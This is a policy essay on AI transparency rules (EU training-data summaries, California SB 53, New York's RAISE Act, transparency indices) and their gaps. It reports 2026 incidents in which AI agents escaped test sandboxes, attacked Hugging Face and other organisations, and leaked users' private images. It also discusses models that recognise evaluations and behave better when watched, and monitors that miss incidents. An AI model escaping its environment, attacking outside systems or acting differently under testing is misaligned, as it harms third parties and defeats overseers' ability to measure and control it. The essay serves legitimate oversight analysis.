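The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models includes a Model Documentation Form. The public has no right to see completed forms, so outsiders can't judge how well companies fill them in. The OECD launched the G7 framework in February 2025. Anyone can read the answers to its questionnaire, but a company can skip it or answer in generalities without breaking any law.

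SB 53 places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. Every three months, they must also send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, according to the National Law Review. Incident reports include the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Developers have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

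These reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, and the public will see only anonymised totals. The office must produce annual reports of these totals from January 2027, according to the law firm ZwillGen.

Few incidents have to be reported under California's SB 53. Most of the reportable incidents described in Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier with First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) involve death, injury or a catastrophe. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, but only if this happens outside testing and significantly raises the risk of catastrophe. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that OpenAI did not have to report under SB 53 that its models had hacked Hugging Face, because they did it during a test and nobody was hurt.

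Legislators had considered a stricter law. They dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 to address opposition to the bill, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. They also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.

New York's law followed a similar path. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the final version cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original size. The law requires the same information in incident reports as California's. Unlike California, New York is creating an office inside its Department of Financial Services with the power to make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). If companies give vague answers, that office may be able to tighten the requirements without a new law.

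### One form, field by field

OpenAI completed its seven-page *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) on 2 September 2026, the day before it put the model on the EU market. It had to follow the rules in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). These summaries are mainly meant to help people with a legitimate interest, such as copyright holders, exercise their rights under EU law.

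| Field | OpenAI's answer | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of data | Over 10 trillion tokens, 1 billion images, and 1 million hours each of audio and video | Answered, in very broad bands |
| Latest data collected | 6 August 2026 | Answered |
| Large public datasets | Text from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages | Partly answered, with no version |
| Commercial licences | "Other", with a note about "broad partnerships" | Vague |
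| Private datasets from third parties | Data from "a diverse set of domains and contexts" | Vague, as the rules largely allow |
| Name of crawler | GPTBot | Answered |
| Most relevant domain names | Categories of site, such as patent repositories | Withheld |
| User data | Interactions with products such as ChatGPT and Codex, subject to opt-outs | Answered |
| Models used to make synthetic data | GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, plus unnamed internal and third-party models | Partly answered |
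| Removal of illegal content | Measures that "may include" filters and classifiers | Vague |

The missing domain names are the most serious gap. According to the Commission's notice, a provider must list the top 10% of domains by amount of content scraped, in the format "example.com". OpenAI named none, and instead wrote that its sources include legal and government resources, document-sharing services, community sites and "region-specific portals".

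OpenAI does have an argument, because the same notice also says providers should give the domains "in a summarised narrative form". The Commission should have chosen between a list and a narrative. But it's hard to see how a summary of domain names can satisfy the rule without naming any.

Suppose a newspaper publisher in Lyon wants to know whether OpenAI trained Astra on its articles. OpenAI's seven-page summary names its crawler, so the publisher can block it from now on. The publisher also learns that OpenAI used Common Crawl, but not which of the archive's many dated versions, so it can't look up which of its pages, if any, were included. The Commission recommends that providers answer individual requests from copyright holders about domains they haven't listed, but this is voluntary, and OpenAI's summary mentions no such service.

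Even the clear answers need careful reading. OpenAI ticked "No" when asked whether it had trained Astra on people's interactions with the model. In the next answer, it disclosed that it may have used their conversations in ChatGPT. Both answers can be true, since Astra had no public users while OpenAI was training it, but someone who read only the first would wrongly conclude that OpenAI had ruled out training on user conversations.

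OpenAI named only one crawler, GPTBot, and gave the collection period for crawled data as roughly March 2013 to May 2026. The company was founded in December 2015, so its crawler can't have collected the earliest material. OpenAI didn't explain the discrepancy, but it may have counted older pages that it obtained from someone else, or given the dates when pages were published rather than collected.

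Some of the vagueness comes from the rules. A provider has to name a private dataset only if its existence is already public, and it never has to reveal how much of each source it used. The Commission chose these limits to protect trade secrets. The Commission also says the AI Office won't check whether a provider used particular works. The office can find that a company filled in the form badly, but it won't routinely compare the answers with the data.

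### How other companies fill in the form

AIAL, a Dublin research group that studies AI accountability, grades these summaries for transparency and usefulness. Its *GPAI Training Transparency* gives OpenAI's Astra summary a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, which is about normal for a leading developer. All eight Anthropic summaries that AIAL has graded also got a D+ for usefulness.

The best grades went to small developers. Pleias, a French company, got A+ on both measures for one summary, and the publicly funded Swiss model Apertus got an A and an A+. These grades show that developers can fill in the form well, but both developers built their models around openly available data, so they had little to hide. A company that scraped much of the web risks lawsuits from copyright holders if it gives details, and it may also lose an advantage over its rivals.

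AIAL's grades involve judgment, and the group openly wants more disclosure, but some of its findings are easy to check. In August, it reported in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled. Some companies, including Mistral, had not identified their crawlers, so website owners cannot block them. The summaries were also hard to find. OpenAI's, for example, was on a general help page about the AI Act instead of with the model's other documents.

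The timing gives some evidence that penalties matter. The duty began in August 2025 for new models, but for the first year the Commission couldn't fine anyone for ignoring it. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, an article in Tech Policy Press, reported in March 2026 that OpenAI, Google and xAI had published no summary that followed the template. By 7 August, five days after the Commission gained the power to impose fines, all three had published one.

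AIAL had found 39 summaries by then and has since found 80, although some of the increase may come from better searching. It also lists 46 models that it thinks need a summary but don't have one, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the Hugging Face attack. AIAL says the list is preliminary because one summary can cover several related models. The AI Office is investigating whether companies have complied.

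The threat of fines therefore seems to have produced documents, but not yet informative ones. A separate California law on training data has had a similar result. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) describes the first filings from OpenAI and Anthropic as broad and generalised, closely following the law's phrase "high-level summary".

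### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

A Stanford-led team has measured disclosure more widely since 2023. It scores each company on one leading model, giving a point for each of 100 facts the company has disclosed. The facts cover how the company built the model, what the model is like, and how people use it after release. For the latest edition, seven companies wrote their own reports, and the researchers prepared reports for six others, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI (Stanford CRFM, *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*, 2025).

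*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Xiong, Liang and Bommasani, 2025) reports that companies' average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about the data and computing power they used for training, and about what happens once people start using their models.

The researchers changed the list of facts for the 2025 edition and added several companies that they had not scored before, so the drop in scores doesn't show that companies suddenly hid a third of what they used to publish. The added companies can't explain the whole drop, since Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta's own score fell from 60 to 31. But the new list may have been harder to satisfy. The researchers could find out how much of the drop came from the new list by scoring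 the 2025 documents against the 2024 list.

The rise in scores in 2024 is better evidence that outside scrutiny can work. All eight previously scored developers improved, by an average of 19 points. AI21 Labs gained 50 points and OpenAI gained one. A public ranking can evidently lead some companies to publish more, but if the gains disappear a year later, it isn't a substitute for a legal duty. The index also gives all disclosures equal weight, so a company gets the same credit for reporting its energy use as for reporting a dangerous test result. We can learn little from IBM's score of 95 about how the most capable systems behave.

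### What has happened to companies that fall short

In February 2026, a watchdog group made the first accusation under SB 53, alleging that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed this (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

*OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes a more specific complaint that followed in September. OpenAI had said in its Frontier Governance Framework that it would assess every new model for four kinds of risk (cyberattack, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and give the model a tier from one to three for each. The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, pointed out that the system cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contained no tiers. OpenAI had tested both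 models under its older Preparedness Framework, which has no category for loss of control.

OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53 and added that the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach. The company may have assigned the tiers privately, but outsiders can't tell. The omission matters because OpenAI's models had broken out of a test two months before Astra's release, and loss of control was the risk readers most needed to understand.

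SB 53's framework duty covers only companies with revenue above $500 million, so the maximum fine for one violation is less than 0.2% of annual revenue, compared with the EU's maximum of 3%. Only California's Attorney General can sue for the SB 53 penalty (*Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, Public.Law), so a watchdog that finds a breach has to persuade that office to act.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* opens with California's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. That opening doesn't rule out a claim based on SB 53, because a breach of another law can count as unfair competition in California.

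Bonta alleges that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If so, the most alarming figure about these incidents came from an investigation, not a disclosure form. Even under subpoena, he says, OpenAI responded with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Forms are likely to reveal less than that to people who can't issue subpoenas.

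Bonta also argues that OpenAI misled the public by claiming that it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight. If a court agrees, safety documents would have an effect that critics tend to overlook, because they give officials a company's own description of its safeguards to compare with its conduct. That prospect could also persuade company lawyers to make future documents vaguer. The court hasn't ruled yet. OpenAI had not provided a requested comment when *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) was published.

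### Why an honest form can still mislead

A company can fill in every field truthfully and still give readers a false impression, partly because it chooses its own tests. SB 53 lets each developer decide which risks to assess and how. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, complained to Fortune that developers get to write their own rules. Two companies can both report that a model passed their cyberattack tests, even if one used a week of expert attacks and the other a multiple-choice quiz. A company can also switch tests if its model does badly on one. An independent auditor might notice, but California dropped its audit requirement.

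Models also increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to tell test conversations from real ones. Given one of each, the best model would have correctly picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Models have become much more capable since then.

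A model that recognises tests can distort results without any dishonesty by the company. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises four tests in five, the company will measure a rate of 1%. The problem is worse for tests of how a model behaves than for tests of what it can do. A model that writes a working exploit has proved that it can, although one that fails may not have tried.

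Companies also have security reasons to disclose less. A detailed account of how a model escaped its test environment could help someone cause another escape, so SB 53 lets companies redact published documents to protect cybersecurity, public safety or trade secrets. Officials must also consider these risks when sharing incident reports with other parts of government. These reasons are good, but the most dangerous findings are also the easiest to withhold. Readers can't tell whether a redaction was necessary unless somebody they trust has seen the full version.

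Readers also can't easily tell from a system card how carefully a company works. David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches and resigned after three and a half years at the company. In an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026, he wrote that AI companies weren't being "nearly careful enough", according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He thought OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care, and called for rigour like that in nuclear plants.

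Robinson mainly criticized what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a system, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures grow as systems become more capable. OpenAI replied that it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices.

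The former employee knew better than almost any outsider how test results became published documents, and he concluded that the problem was the culture rather than a missing rule. A company could comply with every form in the table above and still have the fault he describes. His view alone doesn't prove that the culture is broken, and his criticism doesn't imply that the reports he worked on were false.

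### When disclosure changes what companies do

In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Fung, Graham and Weil examine mandatory disclosure in many other industries. They argue that for disclosure to work, someone has to receive the information when making a decision, understand it and choose differently because of it. The company then has to notice the change and respond by reducing the risk.

Restaurant hygiene grades seem to meet all of these conditions. In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a letter grade from their latest inspection. A diner sees the grade at the door, understands it at once and can walk to another restaurant. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that inspection scores rose, customers responded to the grades, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20%.

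The health result has not held up. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, used better data and found that a large salmonella outbreak had hit southern California before the grades arrived. Illness then also fell in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading. Even in their best-known success, simple, visible grades may therefore have changed scores more than health.

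The US Toxics Release Inventory, the emissions register that King and Lenox used, is a closer comparison for AI. Congress created it in 1986, after the Bhopal disaster. Investors and journalists had more power over a factory than its neighbours, who had little. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) found that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock value on the day the government first released the data.

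The fall in the chemical industry's emissions over the next decade wasn't all due to the inventory. Congress also tightened the law on air pollution in 1990, and factories estimate many of their own figures. Still, the inventory suggests that disclosure can work when the people at risk aren't the company's customers, as is the case with capable AI systems. A diner who chooses a dirty restaurant may get ill, but a business that buys a model with strong hacking skills mostly puts other people's computers at risk. The business has little reason to change supplier because of a worrying system card, and may even find the model more attractive after reading it.

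Ben-Shahar and Schneider reject mandated disclosure almost entirely in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014). They argue that ordinary people don't read disclosures, can't understand most of those they read, and rarely make better decisions as a result. Each new form also leaves people less attention for the others. Legislators keep requiring disclosure because it looks like action, costs the government little and offends few people, so it can take the place of a rule that would work.

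This criticism fits the EU's public summaries quite well, since even specialists had trouble finding them. It is less damaging to disclosures meant for experts, because nobody expects ChatGPT users to study a system card the way diners need to read a hygiene grade. It took only one small watchdog to compare OpenAI's framework with its system cards and tell the press. But expert readers still need someone who will act on what they find, and OpenAI responded to that comparison by saying it was confident in its compliance.

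In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) apply research on disclosure to training data. They find that policies often require facts that don't serve the stated goal, that authorities don't enforce the policies, and that the disclosed facts don't change what developers do or what the public understands. The Astra summary has at least the first weakness. It is meant to help copyright holders use their rights, but they can't learn from it whether OpenAI used their work.

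Taken together, these studies suggest conditions that AI disclosure meets very unevenly:

- **Someone has the information in time.** System cards mostly meet this condition, because they appear at release. The EU summaries did not during the first year, and California's incident totals will arrive long after the incidents.
- **Readers can compare companies.** AI disclosure mostly fails here. The inventory used pounds of each chemical, whereas every AI developer designs its own tests and thresholds.
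- **Somebody checks the facts.** Inspectors award hygiene grades, but AI companies mostly grade themselves.
- **Readers can impose a cost.** The EU and California can fine companies, and the EU can do much more under other parts of the AI Act. Customers have little reason to act, and a watchdog has no power except publicity.
- **The company can respond by reducing the risk.** This is clearly possible. OpenAI's own assessment of Astra contributed to its decision to halt research in the summer of 2026.

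In that last case, the measurement seems to have made a difference before any outsider read about it. Requiring companies to test and record the results may do some good internally even if the public ignores the document. That is a reason to put more effort into choosing which tests the law requires and less into the length of the published summary.

### What would settle the question

The AI Office could resolve the argument over domain names by ruling on one large provider's summary. If it requires a list and companies supply one, researchers can count how many copyright holders use it to opt out, ask for a licence or bring a claim. If hardly anyone does so within a year or two, the summary isn't achieving its main purpose, even if every field is complete.

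The best test of system cards would be for independent inspectors to take a random sample of safety results from several companies, rerun those tests, and then check for the same dangers using different tests that the companies had not seen. If the rerun results matched the published ones but the new results were much worse, the cards would be accurate but misleading. If both matched, there would be much less reason to worry about companies choosing their own tests.

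California's first anonymised incident report will provide a simpler check. OpenAI alone has reportedly admitted to more than 80 losses of control. If the state's total for all developers is close to zero, the definition of a reportable incident excludes most of what officials would want to know.

To find out whether disclosure changes conduct, researchers could track every published result that crosses a company's own warning threshold. For each one, they would record whether the company delayed the release or added safeguards, whether customers, insurers or investors reacted, and whether a regulator asked for more. They should also look at similar results that companies kept private, which would require confidential access. If companies took the same precautions in both cases, the precautions would be due to the testing, and publication would have added little. If they were more careful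 with results they had to publish, that would be the first direct evidence that disclosure forms change how AI companies behave.

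## Which capable systems do the three instruments miss?

A capable system can do harm before any of the three instruments takes effect. A watermark is useful only once a system has made content for people. Many safety promises take effect at a public release or when a test result crosses a threshold, and most disclosure forms are due when a model goes on sale or an accident is serious enough to report.

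The table covers five difficult cases. Each cell gives whether the instrument applies, what it would show, and whether it could stop harm.

| Case | Watermark | Voluntary commitment | Disclosure form |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model used only inside its developer | Mostly doesn't apply. Shows outsiders nothing, since they never see the output. Can't stop harm. | Applies in part, through promises on security and on development. Shows what the company intends. Could stop harm if the company keeps its word. | Applies in part, mainly through reports to officials. Shows the company's own view of the risk. Can't stop harm by itself. |
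| An open-weight model | Applies to services built on the model, but anyone with a private copy can leave the mark out. Shows where some content came from. Can reduce deception only. | Applies until the developer publishes the weights. Shows what it promised to test. Could stop harm only if the developer holds the weights back. | Applies at release. Shows the original model and not the modified copies. Can't stop harm by itself. |
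| An agent that acts without publishing content | Doesn't apply to the actions. Shows nothing about them. Can't stop harm. | Applies if the promise covers tool use or autonomy. Shows which dangers the company agreed to test. Could stop harm if a bad result leads the company to hold the agent back. | Applies to the underlying model and to some incidents. Shows known abilities and past accidents. Can't stop harm by itself. |
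| A developer that signed nothing | Applies where a law requires marks. Shows the origin of content if the developer obeys. Can reduce deception only. | Doesn't apply. Shows nothing. Can't stop harm. | Applies where a law covers the developer. Shows what it would show for a signatory. Can't stop harm by itself. |
| A dangerous ability that no test has found | Applies to content as usual. Shows nothing about the ability. Can't stop harm. | Applies on paper, but no threshold is crossed. Shows a clean result. Can't stop harm. | Applies. An honest form shows no danger. Can't stop harm, and may reassure people wrongly. |

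A voluntary commitment could prevent serious harm in three of the five cases if the company keeps it. Watermarks and disclosure forms, the two instruments that laws now require, can't prevent serious harm by themselves in any of the five.

### Models that stay inside the company

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out the eight promises companies made in July 2023. Three of them apply only to what a company releases to the public. The companies agreed to red-team "all major public releases of new models within scope", publish safety reports for significant public releases, and mark audio and visual content from their "publicly available systems". A company could keep all three promises and still use an untested model in-house without telling anyone.

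The promise to secure model weights covers unreleased models and protects them from theft, but it does little about damage a model causes while running on its developer's own computers.

The words "within scope" narrow the promises further. Where the promises mention particular models, they cover only generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which in July 2023 meant anything stronger than GPT-4 or Claude 2. The think tank CNAS (2023) pointed out that this excluded new models only as capable as GPT-4, and apparently specialised systems too. A model that was mediocre at most tasks but unusually good at designing pathogens might not have been covered.

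Tying promises to a model's release was reasonable in 2023, when a chatbot could do little damage until the public had it. It is less reasonable now, partly because developers test models with some protections switched off. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the models that attacked Hugging Face were running with reduced safeguards so that staff could measure their full hacking ability. These tests are necessary because a company learns little about a model's abilities if the model refuses to try. But they mean that the version in the lab can be more dangerous than the one customers get.

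The gap in coverage of unreleased models has narrowed since 2023. The Seoul commitments cover development as well as release, and OpenAI requires safeguards during development for models at its Critical threshold, "irrespective of deployment plans". California also receives regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use. But developers still judge their own models, and the public sees very little of the results.

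### Open weights and developers that signed nothing

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone who runs a private copy controls the software that picks each token and can use a version without the watermark. The developer can't see what people do with their copies, so it will often have no incidents to report. A system card describes the model as the developer tested it, but a user may since have trained the safeguards away.

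The White House commitment on model weights covers "proprietary and unreleased" weights and aims to prevent "unsanctioned release", so a company that deliberately publishes its weights hasn't broken it.

Voluntary commitments do not cover developers that have made none. A developer outside the twelve whose safety frameworks Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded may test just as carefully, but it may not have committed to a threshold that others can hold it to. Laws on marking and disclosure can still bind it if it is large enough to fall under them and the authorities can enforce them against it.

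American businesses are adopting Chinese open-weight models, so this is already a practical concern. In November 2026, The Record covered a report by the Republican chairs of two House committees that gave Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples. The chairs called the trend a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They were arguing for restrictions, so their view of the danger isn't neutral. But Kimi K3's low price and high ranking in July suggested that the commercial attraction is real.

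A travel company might download one of these models and build a booking assistant for customers in the EU. Because the company supplies the assistant, it has to mark the text the assistant generates. It may know only what the developer chose to publish about the model's dangerous abilities, and the developer may have made no voluntary commitments. California's disclosure law is aimed at developers of the largest models, so using someone else's model probably creates no duty to publish a safety framework. Even a perfect watermark on every reply wouldn't stop another person from using the same weights to attack a hospital's network.

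Open weights let outsiders test a model themselves, which no disclosure form can do. Outsiders don't have to trust the developer's choice of tests, and they may find a danger the developer missed. By then, however, the developer can't recall the copies people have already downloaded.

OpenAI wants governments to set security requirements for developers and also for "inference providers", the services that host and run models for others. Many businesses rent computing power instead of buying it, so a host could detect some misuse of an open model, but not misuse of a copy running on someone's own machines. OpenAI competes with free models and would benefit if they became more expensive to offer.

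### Agents that act without publishing anything

EU law has no separate category for agents. According to Uuk's summary of the Commission's guidance, the AI Act's existing definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model are broad enough to cover them. The transparency rules apply when an agent is meant to interact with people or generate content.

If an agent that manages a hotel's bookings emails a guest, it is generating text for a person, and the marking duty can apply. If it wrongly deletes the bookings database, it has produced no content to mark. An agent that breaks into a network mostly produces code and commands that pass between machines, which the Commission places outside the marking duty.

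This gap is in the marking rule, not the whole Act. According to the same guidance, a model's autonomy and tool use may be decisive when officials designate it as having systemic risk, which brings duties to assess and reduce that risk. The Act's bans on harmful manipulation may also require companies to include safeguards when they design agents.

The wording of the White House promises also covered agents. Companies agreed to give significant attention in red-teaming to tool use, including a model's ability to control physical systems, and to a model's ability to copy itself. That was far-sighted for July 2023. But the promise applied only to major public releases, so it didn't cover agents still in testing.

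### Abilities that no test has found

A company's promise to act when its model becomes dangerous works only if someone notices the danger. Suppose a model can complete a dangerous task in one attempt out of 200. If the company tries 100 times and the attempts are independent, it has about a 61% chance of seeing no success. It would need roughly 600 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing a success. If it releases the model after 100 failures and people make 100,000 attempts, about 500 will succeed.

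In this example, the company has kept its promise and filled in its forms honestly, but the result is still wrong, and a reader of the system card cannot tell. More testing helps with rare successes like this one, but it helps less if the model detects that it is being tested or if nobody has thought of the right task to try.

Companies can also be wrong about their safeguards. On 20 September 2026, a research model at OpenAI found a gap in the restrictions meant to keep it off the internet. The company had written a safety case, a structured argument that the work was safe enough to continue. *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), from the Indian news agency IANS, quotes OpenAI's explanation that this argument "assumed that the model could not access the live internet", which was false. The argument also assumed that monitoring would detect any successful attempt.

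The safety case may still have been useful. Once a company has written down what has to be true for its work to be safe, staff know that they should stop if it turns out to be false. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published a week after the incident, argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration for now, because new abilities can appear at each stage of AI development. A better document would make hidden assumptions easier to find, but someone would still have to test them.

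### The agents that escaped in 2026

The summer's incidents combined several of these cases, because the agents were unreleased, acted on other people's computers and published nothing that a label would have helped with. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in July, thousands of OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment and hundreds of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The attack lasted about two and a half days. According to the California Attorney General's Office, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

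OpenAI has since acknowledged dozens of other incidents, some of which affected government websites in the US and Australia. In some cases, agents leaked ChatGPT users' private images. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations. Meta also revealed that a model had reached real organisations during evaluations, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

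Watermarks were irrelevant to all of this, and so were the White House promises on testing and reporting, which covered only releases. KQED explained that California's incident rule didn't apply to the Hugging Face attack either.

The second incident at OpenAI is better evidence for voluntary measures. After the model got limited internet access on 20 September, the company stopped its training run. It then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and their use with tools, until it had fixed the gap and tested the system again. The pause lasted until 1 October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). No public authority had ordered it. OpenAI's own monitors detected the model this time, whereas in July the company relied on the victim to do so.

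But OpenAI had announced tighter security on 18 August, and a model got around the new controls within five weeks. The company's earlier promises hadn't prevented the failure, though its willingness to stop limited the damage. EconoTimes reports that models and their safeguards now have to pass one safety review before employees can use them outside research and another before public release. OpenAI also says it held back GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. These measures do restrain internal work, but OpenAI sets the standard and decides whether a model has met it.

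### How outsiders learned about the escapes

Much of what the public knows about these events comes from the companies. OpenAI published a technical report on the September incident five days later. Nobody appears to have suffered serious harm, and the model had only reached a public chatbot, so the company might well have kept it quiet. That makes this disclosure more impressive than the one in July, when Hugging Face already knew about the attack.

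Voluntary disclosure was also incomplete, if California is right. Focal News' *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes* (2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI had disclosed only 28 of at least 80 incidents. No court has tested that claim, and some of the missing incidents may have been minor, or OpenAI may have been investigating them before publishing. Even so, by the state's count, anyone who relied only on the public reports would have badly underestimated how often the agents escaped.

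Transluce, an independent research firm, may have found a case that OpenAI hadn't reported. It said it had evidence that an OpenAI agent might have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. Kahn asked OpenAI about it and received no reply.

OpenAI is now making disclosure more systematic. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that on 16 September the company revealed six more incidents and began introducing a new internal process for reporting safety issues. According to EconoTimes, employees can flag an incident for possible publication, and disagreements go to the company's Safety Advisory Group. This gives worried staff an alternative to leaking to the press, but the group that settles disagreements works for the company whose reputation is at stake.

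### Whether EU law reaches a laboratory

The European Commission has had to decide how far its powers extend into this kind of testing. OpenAI and Anthropic first gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the office judged these documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. California complained that OpenAI gave it similarly thin answers.

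On 9 October, the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the AI Office had sent its first requests to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The office asked about external evaluation and monitoring, and about security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of. Virkkunen was speaking to the AI Act's Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts, at a special meeting convened by the European Commission on loss of control, how well people can monitor models, and AI that improves itself.

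Formal investigations could follow in December or January, according to people familiar with the matter cited by Bloomberg (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. It also wants to know whether the agents hit any organisations based in the EU.

The main legal obstacle is that the Act exempts research. Lawyers who doubt that the Commission has jurisdiction point out that both companies' incidents happened during testing. The people who spoke to Bloomberg suggested getting around this by treating the escapes as a failure to assess risk properly during internal research.

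If the exemption covers everything that happens in a test, a company could escape the Act when its model has the fewest safeguards, even if the model enters someone else's network. If the exemption is very narrow, companies may avoid testing for dangerous abilities or become slower to admit that a test went wrong. The Act could sensibly exempt experiments that stay inside the laboratory and cover those that affect other people's systems. The Commission, and eventually the courts, will have to decide whether its wording allows this.

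The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out procedures for looking inside a model. It covers the technical access that providers must give, the choice of independent experts and the steps that lead to a fine. These procedures would reveal far more about a model than another set of voluntary documents, provided they apply to that model.

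### The cryptography statement

The discoveries announced on 5 December 2026 are a different kind of test, because the companies found a danger by looking for it and nothing had escaped. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately discovered flaws in cryptography that parts of the internet rely on for security. The flaws are mathematical, so they existed long before anyone used AI to find them.

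The companies told the US government first and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They are withholding their methods, the exact dates of the discoveries and the names of the affected algorithms. They said the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and no threat to the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies will move their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, several years sooner than planned.

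Probably none of the three instruments would have required this statement. A watermark would not have helped, since nobody was being deceived about who had written something. A system card normally appears with a release, and these models were unreleased. California's reports on internal use might cover such a finding, but they go to officials.

The second White House promise, to work towards sharing information about "dangerous or emergent capabilities" among companies and governments, comes closest to covering unreleased systems. Unlike the promises on testing and public reports, it isn't limited to public releases. The companies did considerably more than the text required, but they committed only to joining or creating a forum for sharing standards and information, not to reporting any particular discovery.

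Telling the government first was a reasonable choice. People who find security flaws often give defenders time to prepare before publishing, and a full account of the method could have helped attackers break systems that most organisations had not yet replaced. The statement cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. If that is right, everyone is safer when a company finds a weakness early and reports it, and a rule that discouraged such testing would do harm.

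The secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking how serious the weaknesses are or how soon others might find them. The companies said they reported "promptly" but gave no dates, so outsiders can't tell whether that meant two days or two months. Information first reached the public in pieces. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that unsettled markets before the government and the companies issued coordinated statements.

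A trusted body with access to the full findings could reduce this drawback without publishing an attack. It could confirm the companies' account of the danger and record when they made and reported each discovery. For now, the arrangement depends on each company choosing to come forward. According to the statement, "American labs are not the only research labs". A developer outside the United States that found the same weaknesses might tell only its own government, or nobody.

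### What would settle the question

The most useful figure for internal models would be the share of serious incidents that a company detects and reports. OpenAI has started a pilot that could help produce it. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside groups (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) whose assessors will examine OpenAI's models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company.

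The assessors could estimate how many incidents go unnoticed with a method biologists use to count animals. Suppose OpenAI's monitors find 80 incidents in a set of logs. The assessors search the same logs without seeing the monitors' list and find 40, including 32 that the monitors also found. The monitors found 80% of the assessors' incidents, so the true total is probably about 100, and both groups probably missed about 12. If the two groups tend to miss the same subtle incidents, the true total is higher. The assessors could then compare their estimate with the number the company reported to officials and the number it published.

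If companies detected nearly all serious incidents and reported them promptly, voluntary disclosure would deserve more trust than critics give it. If they detected most but published only a third, a legal reporting duty that covered testing would bring out much of what they now leave unpublished. If they missed many, better disclosure forms would not help until monitoring improved.

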